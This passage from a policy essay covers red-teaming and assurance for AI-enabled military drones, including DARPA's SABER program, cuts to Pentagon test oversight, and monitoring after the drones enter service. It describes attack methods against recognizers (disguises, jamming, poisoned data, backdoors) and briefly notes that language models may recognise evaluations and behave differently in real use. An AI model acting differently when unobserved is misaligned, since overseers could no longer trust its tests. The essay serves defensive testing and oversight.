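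1. Define success as a breach of the limit, such as a fifth release on one approval or a release outside the search area. Fooling the recognizer is only a step on the way, because the limit already assumes it. The office should also list what the team must leave alone, such as the signals of a nearby airport.
2. Vary the attackers' access. They start with what a person watching from the ground would know, then get the chance to query the recognizer, then design documents, and finally a complete drone with its model.
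3. Let them combine methods. They might copy the recognizer from a contractor's server, use it to design a disguise for a truck, and jam the radio until the operator's picture is too coarse to give the disguise away.
4. Show them the result of each attempt and give them time to change the attack.
5. Have them report what each success took in people, weeks, money and access, and give the report to the officer who accepts the risk as well as to the contractor.
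6. After the repairs, bring the attackers back to look for a way around each one. Rerunning the old attack only checks that the contractor read the report.

The fifth step matters because a red team's success rate depends mostly on how the team spent its time. A commander can do more with "two people with a stolen badge got 100 codes in three weeks" than with "7 percent of attacks succeeded".

A report of no breaches is harder to interpret. One rough check is to have two teams search for weaknesses separately and compare their results. Suppose the first team finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of what the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses, so there may be 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss weaknesses that are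 hard to find.

### SABER

Pentagon cybersecurity testers already work in stages, first looking for weaknesses with the system owners' help and later attacking as an enemy would. Nothing equivalent existed for AI in early 2025, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for prospective bidders by Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages DARPA's SABER program. The briefing listed what the Pentagon lacked: a test range for AI red teams, adequate tools, tried procedures for attack, and guidelines for certifying the teams.

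SABER is meant to fill these gaps by building an exemplary red team. Earlier researchers usually had full control of the pictures and direct access to the AI model, so their results set an upper bound on what attacks can do. The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), calls it an open question whether attacks would reach that bound in practice.

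Contractors build the attack tools, and one of them is to combine the tools into a single kit. Developers who already have AI-enabled vehicles and drones supply the targets. A government team, which may include national laboratories and research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The work covers two kinds of machine:

| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A vehicle that drives itself to a goal | A rotary-wing drone that flies missions on its own |
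| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, laser and radar | Optical and thermal |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Make it fail reconnaissance or strike missions |

Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The solicitation ruled out giving the red team passwords or model parameters in advance. DARPA added in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to none. The red team will also test poisoned training data and vary how easy its attacks are to notice.

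DARPA scores the red team with

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack, $T$ and $C$ are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above the baseline by the last experiment.

Suppose the weights are equal, and the baseline attack leaves the vehicle 80 percent of its speed and uses half the allowed time and money. The score is then 1.67, and the target is 2.33. The red team could reach the target by cutting the vehicle to 29 percent of its normal speed with the same time and money. It could also slow the vehicle no more than the baseline attack did, but use a little under half as much time and money. A higher score means a better red team, which is what DARPA is paying for, but it doesn't measure how fragile the vehicle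 is. To judge that, a buyer needs $P$ by itself, for the worst run as well as the average.

The scope is narrow in other ways. Attackers may hack the computer to change what the vehicle's AI sees, but they may not take over the vehicle's steering directly, although a real enemy would do either. DARPA doesn't fund defenses under SABER, but the attackers will share what they learn with the developers. These limits make sense for a program meant to show what AI adds to the danger. They also mean that a drone could do well in SABER and still be easy to hijack.

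At least three companies have contracts. BAE Systems won one worth up to $3.9 million after a competition with 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026). Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a contract listing. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total up to about $12.6 million.

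BAE's and Lockheed's contracts began on February 1, 2026. If the program's calendar started then, the ground exercise began in June and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November. Three of the four ground experiments should therefore be over, unless the program is late. DARPA had published no results by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence of anything because participants need Secret clearances and DARPA must approve every publication.

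Meanwhile, the vehicles are moving toward armed use. A bidder's question identified the ground system as RACER, DARPA's program for driverless off-road vehicles, and DARPA answered without correcting it. In October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets together at Fort Knox, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 meters away after a person approved the shot, according to *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO. This was a demonstration for visitors, and nobody tried to fool the vehicles.

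### Tests that prove little

A program under pressure can spend a great deal on a test and learn almost nothing from it. A reader of the test plan can often tell in advance:

- The attacks are a fixed list that the contractor has seen. Defenses for language models looked nearly perfect on such lists and then failed against attackers who studied them.
- The contractor chose the scenarios. If it picks flat desert at noon, the result covers flat desert at noon. Testers should choose the places and weather themselves, after the design is final.
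- The report gives one average. If nine paint patterns never fool the recognizer and a tenth always does, the average is a 10 percent failure rate, but the enemy will use the tenth pattern on every truck.
- The contractor may repeat a failed test. A device that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test by luck, but a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The report has to include every attempt.
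- The system can recognize the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars could, and until 2015 their software cut pollution in the laboratory and let it rise on the road.

A recognizer with a hidden backdoor passes every ordinary test, but a system can also pass its tests and fail in use without anyone planning it. Language models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and a supply agent that behaves well for that reason may behave differently with real suppliers. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by mixing planted emails into the agent's normal work. The payment system applies the spending cap whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching.

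### Putting the evidence together

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence to show that the fleet can release at most four munitions per approval, because no single test establishes it. They do this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The claim about the fleet holds if three smaller ones do: no munition can leave a drone without a code, the station issues at most four codes per approval, and each code opens one lock once. The engineers then attach evidence to each smaller claim.

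| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring drawings, compared with real drones | Nothing except the lock powers the release mechanism | Changes that mechanics make later |
| Trying all eight combinations | The lock's logic is right | Worn or overheated parts |
| 3 million varied bench requests | Accidental failures are rarer than one in a million | Deliberate attack |
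| Red team | What an enemy would need to get a fifth release | Attacks that nobody on the team thought of |
| Flight tests | The parts work together in wind and vibration | Rare failures |
| Outside reviewers | Gaps in the argument itself | Facts that nobody gave them |

The doubts about each claim add up. If the program is 95 percent sure of each of the three smaller claims, in the worst case it can be only about 85 percent sure of the whole. Splitting the argument into 20 claims would make the case look more thorough, but each claim would need far stronger evidence to keep the whole at 95 percent.

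An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, the British term for an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A good defense is to pay someone to list every way the claim could be false, starting with things like the maintenance cable. The program must then answer each doubt with evidence, or an official must sign to accept the doubt.

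### Who checks the Pentagon's weapons

The Pentagon's independent checker is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in use. Directive 3000.09 makes the office's director responsible for judging whether autonomous weapons have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes the directive as applying this duty to weapons "under DOT&E oversight", so the search drone gets this check only if it is on the office's list.

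In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The order said the office's work included "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. It put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes on programs outside their expertise. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes the details. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the oversight list shrank from 265 programs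 to 173. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stored the office's test data, and staff told GAO they had trouble overseeing programs for about two months without it.

Warren and Norcross oppose the cuts, and the findings they quote describe a higher risk of fielding weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" but don't name a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught. GAO also attributes the shorter list to several factors, so some programs might have come off it without the cuts. But when fewer people are writing reports, a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence that there are none. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon hadn't supplied an analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026 and had missed a deadline for telling Congress how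 they affected testing.

The gap is probably widest for weapons like the search drone. The Pentagon buys many new systems through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring oversight of them by law. The office is one of SABER's partners, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. If SABER produces a good method for attacking AI systems, the office will have to adopt it with a much smaller staff.

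The public can also see less, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That is a fair worry about future reports but a weak reason to withdraw old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. Researchers have lost one of the few official records they could use to learn which AI failures recur.

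The military services still have their own testers, but GAO complained in December 2025 that Pentagon policies don't bring them in early enough. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by August.

The National Academies gave the Air Force similar advice in 2023. They expected most attackers to reach an AI system through ordinary hacking, so they wanted testers to add attacks on the model and its data to the usual cybersecurity tests. They also wanted a well-resourced red team to start during development and work closely with the testers, so that each weakness it finds becomes a test. The drone program should therefore hire its own red team now. The program should send the findings to the independent office, but it shouldn't count on the office to repeat the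 work.

### After the drones enter service

Some of the evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the drones enter service. The National Academies warn of slow changes that degrade a model, such as dirt on a sensor, a changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software. The program needs a monitor that compares what happens each day with what the tests predicted.

With the higher reporting threshold, the fleet should report about one civilian vehicle a day by mistake. If these mistakes are random, five or more in a day will occur by chance about once in nine months, so five is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Missed launchers are harder to spot because they produce no reports. The fleet should find about 3.5 launchers a day, and two days in a row without any would occur by chance about once in three years. Such a gap might mean the enemy has new paint, or only that it has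 moved its launchers. A commander can find out by parking a mock launcher in the search area and flying a drone over it.

The monitor needs testing too. The National Academies point out that nobody can try every possible backdoor trigger, and advise testers to make the model fail on purpose with a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the failure. On the drone, testers could load a recognizer that overlooks every striped truck and time how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

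Each retrained recognizer needs its own test. To show again that it misreports fewer than one civilian vehicle in 5,000, testers must run it on 15,000 new pictures without an error. They must also retry every disguise that has worked before. They can't keep reusing the same pictures, because developers will gradually tune the model to them. Collecting new ones is hard to reconcile with the need to retrain within days when the enemy changes its paint. The program could field the new recognizer after 1,500 pictures without an error, which support a claim of one error in 500, and lower the lock's cap from four releases per approval to one until the full test is done. Until then, the worst case would be 30 people instead of 120.

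Somebody must also have the power to stop the drones. It has to be people in uniform, because the June White House memorandum bars companies from holding that power over AI that American forces depend on. An operator should be able to lock the munitions on one drone at once, and the commander to lock the whole fleet, without asking anyone. Unlocking the fleet should also require the agreement of a test officer who doesn't report to that commander. Commanders will object that this lets a desk officer keep their drones grounded in the middle of a battle. A 24-hour deadline would partly answer that objection. If the test officer hasn't decided by then, the fleet could fly again at one release per approval.
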